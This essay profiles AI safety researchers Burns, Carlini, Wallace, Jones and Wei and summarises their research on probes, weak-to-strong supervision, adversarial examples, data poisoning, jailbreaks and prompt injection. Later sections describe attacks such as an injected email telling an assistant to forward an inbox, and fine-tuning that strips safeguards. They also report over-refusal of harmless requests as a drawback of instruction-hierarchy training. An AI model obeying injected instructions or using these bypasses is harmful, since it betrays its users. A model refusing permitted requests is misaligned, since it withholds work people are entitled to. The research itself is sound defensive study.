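The method depends on the claim that few things inside a model behave as truth does, with opposite values for a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind disproved this claim in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could track whether the question contains more than ten words, giving 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every long question, and the reverse for every short one. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, but would depend only on length.

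The proof shows that such probes exist, but the researchers acknowledged that training might never produce them, so they ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts and trained probes to sort positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

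Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so another experiment inserted a character called Alice's opinion of the review, which was randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the probes still predicted her view on the affected examples.

Burns's own paper contained a hint of the trouble. He and his co-authors had also tried a standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which the activations vary most, with no consistency rule. It scored 70.1%, barely below the full method's 71.2%. Most of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from using pairs of opposite statements, and little from the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair the method, points out that the subtraction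 step removes the most prominent difference between the statements, their wording, but the next most prominent difference need not be truth.

The Alice result matters most for Burns's purpose. If a model becomes better informed than the people using it, its activations might contain both the true answer and the answer a human expert would give. The two would agree on every question people can check, so a probe that had picked up the expert's answer would pass those tests and then give wrong answers on the questions where people needed help.

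The 2022 paper also thanked people outside Berkeley who worked on the same problem. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave advice and resources early in the project. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped define the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as a theoretical question about the worst case, discussed the longer-term implications with the team. Burns therefore had contacts at AI companies while still a student.

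### OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023. Its job was to work out, within four years, how to align systems much smarter than people, that is, to make them pursue what their developers and users intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had run the company's existing alignment team. Most of that team moved to the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI also promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

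In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, praised the money and the willingness to change course but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Leike's existing approach had relied on human feedback, AI systems that help people evaluate other systems, and eventually AI systems that do alignment research. A sceptic can object that the last step requires people to trust research they may be unable to check, which is the problem the team was meant to solve.

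### A weak model teaches a strong one

Burns was first author of the team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied this difficulty experimentally. People can judge whether today's chatbots give polite and accurate replies, but they could not judge a million lines of complicated code written by a much more capable system. Nobody had such a system in 2023, so the experiment used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the system that the supervisor cannot fully check.

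The researchers first trained the small model, the weak teacher, on questions with correct answers. The teacher then labeled a new set of questions, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. That copy's score, the strong ceiling, represents what the large model can do with perfect teaching.

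To measure success they defined the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 12 of the 20 available points, so the gap recovered is 60%. A student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would also score 60% and recover none of the gap. This percentage doesn't show how large the gap is. With a teacher at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling at 80%, the gap recovered is 50%, but the student is only one point better than the teacher.

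Burns and his colleagues reasoned that a student can beat its teacher because the student, a large model, has already learned the relevant abilities from its original training on vast amounts of text. The labels only have to indicate which task people want done, and even labels full of errors can do that. The 2022 paper also assumed that the model already had the knowledge.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute. Access to these models is one reason a doctoral student interested in the question might prefer OpenAI, since at Berkeley Burns had worked with models that were free to download. But the experiment does not need the largest models, and the team pointed out that anyone could run it with any pair of weaker and stronger models. OpenAI released code and offered $10 million in grants for outside research (OpenAI, *Weak-to-strong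 generalization*, 2023).

The results varied greatly by task. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability typically recovered around half of the gap. The team added a training term that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident predictions even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

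Chess puzzles were harder. When the teacher was tiny, the student recovered almost none of the performance gap, and larger students recovered less than smaller ones. Training in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped on chess but did little for the language tasks.

The method worked best on tasks with clear right answers and worst on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot replies people will prefer. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the conversations, without any preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. This is the most worrying of the results, because reward modelling was the task closest to actual alignment work and developers use reward models to train real chatbots.

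In the reward modelling experiments with a large gap between the teacher and student models, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to reproduce the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but the researchers could find the peak only by looking at the correct answers, which somebody supervising a superhuman system would not have. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging if the trend continues.

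Another experiment in the paper is linked to Burns's work at Berkeley. On some of the language tasks, a simple probe trained on GPT-4's activations with the correct answers scored 72%, while the model scored 82% when fully trained on them. The probe scored 78% when the model had first been trained on the weak teacher's labels, so those flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

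Burns and his colleagues named two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. A future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may imitate its human supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also probably seen questions like the test questions, with human answers, in its original training. Training data would contain no such examples of a superhuman ability, so that ability might be harder to draw out. They also said that none of their methods worked in every setting and described the methods as proofs of concept.

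Later work has mostly confirmed that caution. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several changes to the training and found that only the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, traced the limits mainly to the quality of the weak model and the training objective. It also warned against training the strong model for too long, which matches what Burns's team had seen.

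Burns thanked Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Christiano in the acknowledgements for "many formative discussions over the years". Erik Jones, then at Berkeley, commented on a draft.

### The end of the team

The superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

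That month Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised 20%. The team received a much smaller share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassess every quarter. One source said that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. That vagueness would have made the promise hard to enforce. The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but their account agrees with what Leike said publicly.

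Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile. Leike had gone there soon after leaving OpenAI. It is unclear whether Burns stayed at OpenAI in the months between their moves.

### Labels without a teacher

At Anthropic, Burns co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which trains a model without a teacher. In its method, internal coherence maximization, the model produces its own training labels and then revises them until they form a coherent set.

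In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every example. A program then looks for contradictions, such as two solutions to the same sum that end in different numbers but are both labeled correct, and keeps the consistent combination of labels to which the model assigns the highest probability. Next, the researchers divide the examples into groups, train the model on all but one, use it to relabel the group they left out, and remove contradictions again. After doing this for each group, they train the model on the new labels and repeat the process, which keeps the labels that are easy to predict from the others.

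The method combines ideas from both of Burns's earlier papers. Logical consistency replaces an answer key, as in the Berkeley paper, and training brings out an ability the model already has, as in the OpenAI paper. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), it is one of several methods that have matched ordinary training on correct labels without using any for the task itself. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on a huge amount of text is the best available guide to which sets of answers are plausible, so preferring coherent answers keeps it from fitting noise.

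The Google DeepMind objection still applies to some extent. If a model clearly represents what a typical internet writer believes, labels that follow those beliefs will also be coherent, even where the beliefs are false. Researchers can rule this out on tasks with known answers, but success there is weaker evidence about the tasks the method was developed for, which people cannot check.

### Four days at CAISI

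CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests frontier models and supports technical standards for them. Christiano, whom Burns had thanked in both papers, was its head of AI safety under the old name.

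When the department chose Burns, his employer was in a bitter dispute with the government. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk, and a court case followed.

Ian Duncan of *The Washington Post* reported that Burns started work on a Monday in April 2026 and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Hansen, writing for the government technology site MeriTalk, says the *Post* reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

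Mitchell (2026) gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published on Thursday 23 April by the *Daily Signal*, a conservative news site. Mitchell reported that the Commerce Department had selected Burns but picked somebody else while he was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a note at the end of the article, an earlier version had described Burns as leaving CAISI.

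Both accounts can be literally true. A new federal employee may spend the first week on paperwork and briefings, so someone who started on Monday could still be onboarding on Thursday. The accounts differ on whether the government removed a serving director or changed its mind about a candidate. The *Post*'s version is more specific and explains the timing, although it rests on unnamed sources. The department had an obvious interest in making the episode sound like a routine change of plan, and its statement did not give a reason for the change. Later coverage has mostly followed the *Post*. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, for instance, calls Burns CAISI's previous director.

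Burns's job at Anthropic was on his public LinkedIn profile, where Hansen found it, so the officials who chose him probably knew about it and did not mind. People at the White House probably found out later and disapproved.

The reported objection to appointing Burns was about Anthropic, and nothing in the reports suggests that the White House was weighing conflicts of interest in general. A conflict of interest would have been a reasonable argument against him, because CAISI evaluates the models of Anthropic and its competitors, and he had just left Anthropic. Governments usually deal with such conflicts by making officials sell their shares and stay out of certain decisions. A strict ban would make it hard to find a director who has worked with the most capable models, because few people outside the companies have.

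The department appointed Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told the news site Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), though the department's April announcement had simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, the head of the standards institute, took over as acting director.

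In the same period the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, and lifted them about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's own account of a government test, so it should carry less weight than a published result.

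By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the *Post*'s account is right, the White House was already deciding in April who could run the centre.

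There appears to be no public report of what Burns did next. In July 2026 his website did not name an employer. It listed four papers, none from Anthropic, and his Rubik's Cube records.

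## Nicholas Carlini, from computer security to Google and Anthropic

Nicholas Carlini came to AI safety from computer security, and for most of his career concern about an AI catastrophe had little influence on his work. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at Berkeley in 2013 and a doctorate there in 2018 under David Wagner. He then spent seven years at Google. Since March 2025 he has worked at Anthropic, where he tests whether hackers could use the company's models for espionage, theft or sabotage.

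Carlini almost skipped the doctorate because of the writing. He had taken remedial writing classes as an undergraduate and knew how many papers doctoral students have to write, he said on the Latent Space podcast, in the episode *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*. He enjoyed attacking things. For one research paper, he showed that printf, the function C programmers use to display text, can in principle run any program. He admits that this has almost no practical use, but it is a typical security result because it shows that a seemingly harmless function can do far more than its designers intended.

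### Testing defences against an informed attacker

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. Designs leak, and defenders can rarely find out who has learned them, so a system that relies on a secret design may fail without warning. Computer security researchers make the same assumption about other defences, and accept a defence only if it withstands an attack designed by someone who knows how it works.

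When Carlini began working on defences against adversarial examples, the subtly altered pictures that fool image classifiers, machine learning researchers usually tested their defences only against existing attacks. Those attacks often failed, but this proved little because other people had devised them before the defence existed.

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to make classifiers immune to altered images and were trying to detect the images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) collected ten such detectors from seven papers of the previous year, including one by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the designers had not released their code. They tested the detectors against an attacker who did not know a detector was there, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its general design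 but not its exact settings.

*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), which used the results as a benchmark for a new detector, reports that five of the detectors reliably caught pictures made by the unaware attacker. But all ten failed against the fully informed attacker, and also against an attacker with partial knowledge. Each detector relied on some difference between natural and altered pictures that its designers thought was unavoidable. Carlini and Wagner found that these differences were side effects of particular attacks, and that an attacker who knew about them could avoid them.

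One difference came from the choice of test images. Researchers often used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose edges are almost always black, and altered digits were easy to detect because the changes disturbed those black pixels. Ordinary photographs have no such border, so Carlini and Wagner advised later designers to test on more than MNIST. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review, lists their other recommendations, which are to use strong attacks, make more than one assumption about what the attacker knows, and report false alarms as well as successes, since a detector that flags every picture will catch every attack.

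Carlini and Wagner repeated the exercise the next year with Anish Athalye, then a doctoral student at MIT. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. This time the defences were meant to make the classifier answer correctly despite the tampering.

Most attacks of this kind depend on the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Several of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless. Attacks that relied on it failed, so the model looked robust, but the pictures that fooled it still existed and could be found in other ways. The three researchers broke six of the defences completely and one in part. The two that held up both used adversarial training, which means training the model on pictures altered to fool it so that it learns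 to classify them correctly.

They also explained how designers could catch the mistake. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture. If such an attack fails, that shows only that the attack is broken. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, another leading conference, and Carlini argued in his talk there that the field's usual way of evaluating defences was inadequate.

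Researchers accepted the rule before they could apply it reliably. In 2020 Carlini and three co-authors broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, even though the designers had generally tried to test them against informed attackers. A designer who has spent a year on a defence has little reason to spend another month trying to break it, which may be why outsiders keep finding attacks that designers miss.

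The standard is arguably too severe, because most real attackers are lazy. A spam filter that stops 95% of spam is worth having even if a determined spammer can get past it. Carlini now doubts that the original problem mattered much. His usual example was a photograph of a cat that a classifier mistook for guacamole, and in October 2025 he asked an audience of language model researchers whether they knew anyone who cared about that. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) says he does not regret the eight years, because researchers learned a lot from them. The testing method has proved more useful than the image classifiers.

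Chatbots gave this research a more practical use. Their developers try to prevent jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Carlini and researchers from several AI companies tested twelve recent defences against these attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks got through. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

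The result closely resembles the one from 2017, but companies that sell chatbots have to rely on imperfect defences. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, Anthropic has said that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak and that the company tries to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to find. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who follows Carlini's work closely on his blog, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any forbidden request, against its Claude Mythos model. The useful measure of such a defence is how much time and money an informed attacker needs to break it.

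### Seven years at Google

Carlini joined Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories, straight after his doctorate. He later called it a dream job and by far the best place to do open research on the problems he cared about. His work there began with fooling models and expanded to stealing from them and corrupting them. He presents the main results on his home page.

In 2020 Carlini and two colleagues showed that someone who can only query a neural network may be able to reconstruct an almost identical copy of it. In 2021 he and ten co-authors queried GPT-2 and recovered hundreds of passages from its training data, some with personal information. Theorists had known that such leaks were possible, but few people expected one from a real language model. He and other colleagues also found that an outsider could cheaply take control of about 0.01% of the pictures in widely used training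 sets, or 40,000 pictures in a set of 400 million.

According to Latent Space, OpenAI and others restricted the technical details that customers could request after Carlini and his co-authors extracted part of the internal workings of commercial models. Such research can embarrass competitors, and sometimes the researcher's own employer, so it depends on employers willing to let staff publish it.

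Google merged its Brain laboratory into DeepMind in 2023. In March 2025 Carlini announced that he was leaving because publishing security research had become much harder. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that DeepMind's leaders did not share two of his beliefs. The first was that researchers should publish work on security flaws in machine learning by default, because the field has much to learn and little time. The second was that they should write papers for other scientists, without the polish of a press release or the hedging of a legal document.

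Outsiders might not have noticed any difficulty, since his papers kept appearing. He said he had written them only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and blamed only the leadership. He declined to describe particular disputes, and he published only a shortened version of the document he had sent to his colleagues.

This is only Carlini's side of the argument. A company can reasonably review a paper on how to attack its products, because it may need time to fix them before publication. Without examples, outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind's review went further than that. However, Carlini's complaint about hedged language suggests that managers were concerned with more than timing.

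### Company, non-profit or university

Carlini spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic, starting his own security non-profit, and taking a university post. He considered the university only briefly, but the non-profit was a serious option, with several potential funders and many of the practical details worked out.

Carlini, who studies the security of large models, chose Anthropic mainly because at a company that trains them he could influence their design before anyone outside used them. Academics usually get access after release, when the developer has already made the important choices. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the company's willingness to change a model when a researcher finds a problem, even if that delays its release.

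He also thought the job suited him. He believes his papers stand out because he is good at building things himself, and that he is less good at telling other people how to build them. Professors and non-profit directors mostly do the latter. Hendrycks, by contrast, chose a non-profit partly because he wanted to do more than technical work.

Finally, he could easily undo the choice. If Anthropic turned out badly, he could leave after two months, and "no one but me is worse off for it". A non-profit or university post would have committed him for two or three years, because leaving sooner would have wasted donors' money and other people's time. He promised Anthropic one year and said that afterwards he might do independent research, become an academic or stay.

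Quitting a company is simple, but people may find it harder to go through with than they expect, because they get used to the salary, the colleagues and the access to unreleased models. Carlini acknowledged part of this eight months later, when he told readers that he would benefit financially if language models succeeded and that they should judge his opinions with that in mind. He thought he would have the "moral compass" to resign if he concluded that the costs outweighed the benefits.

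Carlini explained why he was leaving one large AI company for another. He had talked for more than twenty hours with people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers, and had concluded that they shared his view of publishing. As he understood it, the company kept its methods for training better models private but published safety research, because every developer needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how.

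"Never trust a company completely," Carlini wrote. He added that a company does not want anything, and that what matters is what its people want and what its procedures make easy or difficult. In a footnote, he admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

That footnote matters to anyone who would treat his decision as general advice. By 2025 Carlini had published for a decade, had several best paper awards and could have raised money for his own organisation. He could bargain over his freedom to publish, and he acknowledged that most people cannot dictate the terms of their employment. A new graduate at the same company might have the same job title but much less freedom. His other two reasons apply more widely, since a new graduate can also ask which kind of work suits them and how hard it would be to leave.

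### His view of long-term risk

Carlini started from attacks that anyone could demonstrate on an existing system, whereas Hendrycks had decided to work on safety before he reached Berkeley, and Burns was already working as a doctoral student on how to get true answers from models that know more than people do. Carlini co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, so he knew the wider safety agenda, but he has said he used to regard some of the more speculative risks as science fiction.

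In 2024, while still at Google, Carlini told Latent Space that he agreed neither with people who expected AI to transform everything by 2027 nor with those who dismissed it. His own predictions had wide margins of error, and he thought other people's should too. He needed some idea of the future to choose which security problems to study, because a model that works alone poses very different dangers from one whose actions people always check.

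That September, in remarks that Willison posted, Carlini compared alignment with the problem he knew best, keeping image classifiers from being fooled. That goal is simple and precisely defined, yet researchers had written thousands of papers on it in ten years with very limited progress. Getting a model to refuse a dangerous request looks easy until someone rephrases the request. "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time," he told the alignment researchers. The comparison is discouraging, but it concerns defence against an opponent who keeps trying, and it is less informative about whether a model would cause harm when nobody is trying to make it do so.

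When Carlini joined Anthropic in March 2025, he did not expect full artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything a person can, within two or three years. He added that if it began to look possible within his first year, he should probably rethink his plans completely. A week later, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he would not be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or if they had only become cheaper and somewhat better after five.

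By November 2025 Carlini's work had changed more than his forecast. He was spending about half his time on the risks he had once called science fiction. Two or three years earlier he had spent nearly all of it on attacks such as adversarial examples, corrupted training data and model theft. He still mostly disagreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. But he thought people should answer the argument with evidence rather than dismiss it as science fiction, since the chatbots of 2025 would have sounded like science fiction ten years earlier.

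He described his new work as including measuring how well models can break into computers and preventing jailbreaks that might one day help someone make a biological weapon. Both involve a human attacker. He said he did not know how to do useful research on misalignment, the danger that a model itself pursues harmful ends, and encouraged people who did know to try. He has moved much closer to the concerns of the students who came in worried about catastrophe, but he works mostly on the ones that a security researcher already knows how to study.

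He also estimated that about 80% of the papers at the conference where he was speaking aimed to make language models better, and that 10% to 20% had something to do with safety, depending on how generously one counted. He wanted to recruit safety researchers from the 80%. He was not interested in moving researchers from present harms to future ones, or the reverse, because people have particular skills and cannot simply switch problems. His appeal is a little awkward because he works for a company that employs many people to make models better, and he conceded that people should take his position into account when judging what he says.

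### Flaws found by AI

In the same October talk, Carlini described CyberGym, a benchmark from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley that tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in about a thousand programs. When the group wrote its paper, the best model reproduced the flaws in about 13% of them. Later in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 66% with thirty attempts at each program. Carlini considered thirty attempts fair in this setting because an attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can keep trying. He expected models to soon find and exploit previously unknown flaws.

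In early 2026, at the security conference [un]prompted, Carlini showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finding and exploiting flaws in popular open-source programs, according to Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026). He had already tested its successor, Mythos, in February, just after Anthropic opened it to its own staff. He slipped away from the events of a wedding in Bali to try it and was astonished by what it could do, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, a summary of a Bloomberg report.

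That April, 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quoted him as saying that he had found more bugs with Mythos in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life. Anthropic employs him, so he had an interest in promoting the model, but he was comparing those weeks with well over a decade of finding bugs. People who receive bug reports noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains part of the Linux kernel, said that reports written with AI had gone from obvious rubbish to real flaws within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the curl project, was spending hours a day on them, as Willison recorded.

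Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners at first, so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). A head start helps more when people can make repairs quickly. If a model finds flaws faster than a few volunteers can fix them, unrepaired flaws accumulate, and anyone who gets a comparable model can find them too.

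Carlini's year at Anthropic had ended by this time, and he stayed, apparently without announcing a decision. Risky Business interviewed him as an Anthropic researcher on 24 April, and he was still there in June. He had said that very rapid progress would make him reconsider everything, but there is no public account of how he weighed that in the spring of 2026, when the models began to outperform him in his speciality.

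### The trip to Washington

In June 2026 Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported that it had found a jailbreak for Mythos and its publicly available sister model, Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Commerce officials would meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff the following Monday: Carlini; Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable.

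Carlini's results since 2017 suggest that no developer could release a capable model if any jailbreak were reason to withdraw it. The government had a better argument if this jailbreak gave attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's findings, said they involved requests that support defensive work, and other specialists said that competing models had the same weakness. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. US officials said they had run their own tests and found a problem that needed fixing.

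The dispute ended after more engineering work. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem, but the National Security Agency and CAISI, the centre Burns had briefly been chosen to run, judged the changes insufficient and asked for more, a US official told Axios. The models returned on 1 July, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The article credits Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, with taking government specialists line by line through how the models behave under stress. It does not mention Carlini, so it is hard to say how much he contributed. Officials and companies still had to agree on how the government would approve later models.

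## Eric Wallace, Erik Jones and Alexander Wei, who went from testing language models to company jobs

Eric Wallace, Erik Jones and Alexander Wei were doctoral students at Berkeley at around the same time, and each published research on how language models fail. Wallace and Wei then joined OpenAI, and Jones joined Anthropic. Wallace and Jones continued to work mainly on safety, while Wei became known for improving models' reasoning, especially in mathematics.

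They also worked on some of the same problems. In 2024 Wallace and Wei wrote a paper with Steinhardt, Haghtalab and others about fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some companies sell this as a service, and the researchers showed that a customer could use it to remove a model's safeguards with training examples that each looked harmless.

### Three doctorates about failure

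Wallace's advisers were Dan Klein, who studies language processing, and Dawn Song. He was one of Carlini's co-authors on the 2021 study that recovered training text from GPT-2. The team picked out 1,800 passages of GPT-2's output that looked like copies and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data. Some of that text had appeared in only one document, so a model can memorize passages that don't appear in many documents. A company that trains a model on private records risks revealing parts of them to anyone who can use the model.

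In 2023 Wallace and three colleagues found that someone who slips examples into a model's training data can make the model respond in a chosen way whenever a certain phrase appears, whatever the task. While he was a student, Wallace also worked on making models better. ML Anthology's *Wallace, Eric* lists the 2023 paper along with one on InCoder, a model that writes and completes computer code. In 2022 he and several colleagues published a paper on a crossword-solving program that outperformed the best human players.

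Jones came to Berkeley from Stanford and worked under Steinhardt. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave him a fellowship in 2022. Its biography of him, *Erik Jones*, places him in the computer science programme, which settles the doubt about his department. At that time he wanted to make future systems "more predictable, reliable, and aligned with human preferences".

His main doctoral result was a method for automated auditing of language models. Auditing means searching a model systematically for behaviour its developers do not want. People often do this by hand, writing prompts and reading the answers, so they mostly find failures they had already thought of. In automated auditing, a person turns the unwanted behaviour into a score, and a program searches for prompts and answers that score highly. For example, a harmless-looking prompt that leads to an insult could get a high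 score.

The search is difficult because a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 3 × 10²³ different five-token prompts, too many for any program to try. There is also nothing halfway between two tokens, so a program cannot improve a prompt by tiny adjustments, as it could with the pixels of a picture.

At the 2023 ICML conference, Jones, Dragan, Aditi Raghunathan and Steinhardt presented a search method that copes with this. They used it to find innocuous openings that GPT-2 and a larger model, GPT-J, completed with insults about public figures, and French prompts that the models continued in English. A human tester would have been unlikely to write many of these prompts. Most users would never write them either, so the method can show that a failure exists but not how often users will encounter it.

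Wei took a less direct route to the subject. *Alexander Wei*, a Facebook Research biography from 2022, when he held a fellowship from the company, lists Haghtalab, Steinhardt and Michael I. Jordan, a senior figure in machine learning and statistics, as his advisers. Wei described his interests as a mixture of algorithms, economics and machine learning, and did not mention safety. One of his papers studied how a platform can learn buyers' and sellers' preferences while matching them.

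In 2023 Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt published *Jailbroken*, which gives two reasons why safety training fails on some requests. The first is that a model is trained both to follow instructions helpfully and to refuse dangerous requests, and someone can word a request so that these aims conflict. The second is that safety training covers much less ground than the model's original training on vast amounts of text, so the model may understand and answer a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered.

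The three researchers tried forbidden requests from the companies' own tests on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and for every request they found at least one way of asking that worked. They argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because larger models understand more forms of request. A safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, or attackers will use the abilities that the safeguard lacks.

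### Whose instructions count

Wallace taught a Berkeley course in the summer of 2023 and was publishing from OpenAI by April 2024. His first major paper there dealt with conflicts between instructions from different people.

An application built on a language model combines the developer's general instructions, called a system message, with the user's requests and sometimes text from web pages or emails. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often gave all this text the same authority. An assistant with access to someone's email might then obey a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. They compared this to an operating system that lets every program do anything.

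Their remedy ranks the system message first, then the user, then text from web pages and other tools. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. A car salesman chatbot, for example, should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for one dollar.

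For instructions that fit together, the team split a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the different levels and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For instructions that conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Other language models generated most of the attacks, so the team did not need people to invent them.

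They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a copy similarly trained without it. Resistance to attack rose on all the main tests, including by 63% for attempts to make the model reveal its system message. The researchers had deliberately left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract passwords. Resistance to those rose by up to 34%, so the model had learned more than how to resist the attacks it was trained on. Its scores on general language tests stayed about the same. Describing the ranking in the system message without special training worked much less well.

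The main drawback was over-refusal. The new model did worse than the ordinary one on two sets of harmless requests that the team had designed to look suspicious. It also treated every instruction in a web page as hostile, a rule the team said it might refine later. In a paper, Wagner's group at Berkeley had gone further and trained models to also ignore every instruction in the user's input. That suits a program that only summarises documents, but not a chatbot, which has to follow its user's instructions.

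Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed. They had not yet designed new attacks against the finished defence, as Carlini habitually does. Even so, OpenAI adopted the approach in its products, and other researchers have extended it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the 2024 paper with the first training-based response to the problem. It proposes five levels of authority and heavier penalties when a model breaks the most important rules.

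### Teaching a model its own rules

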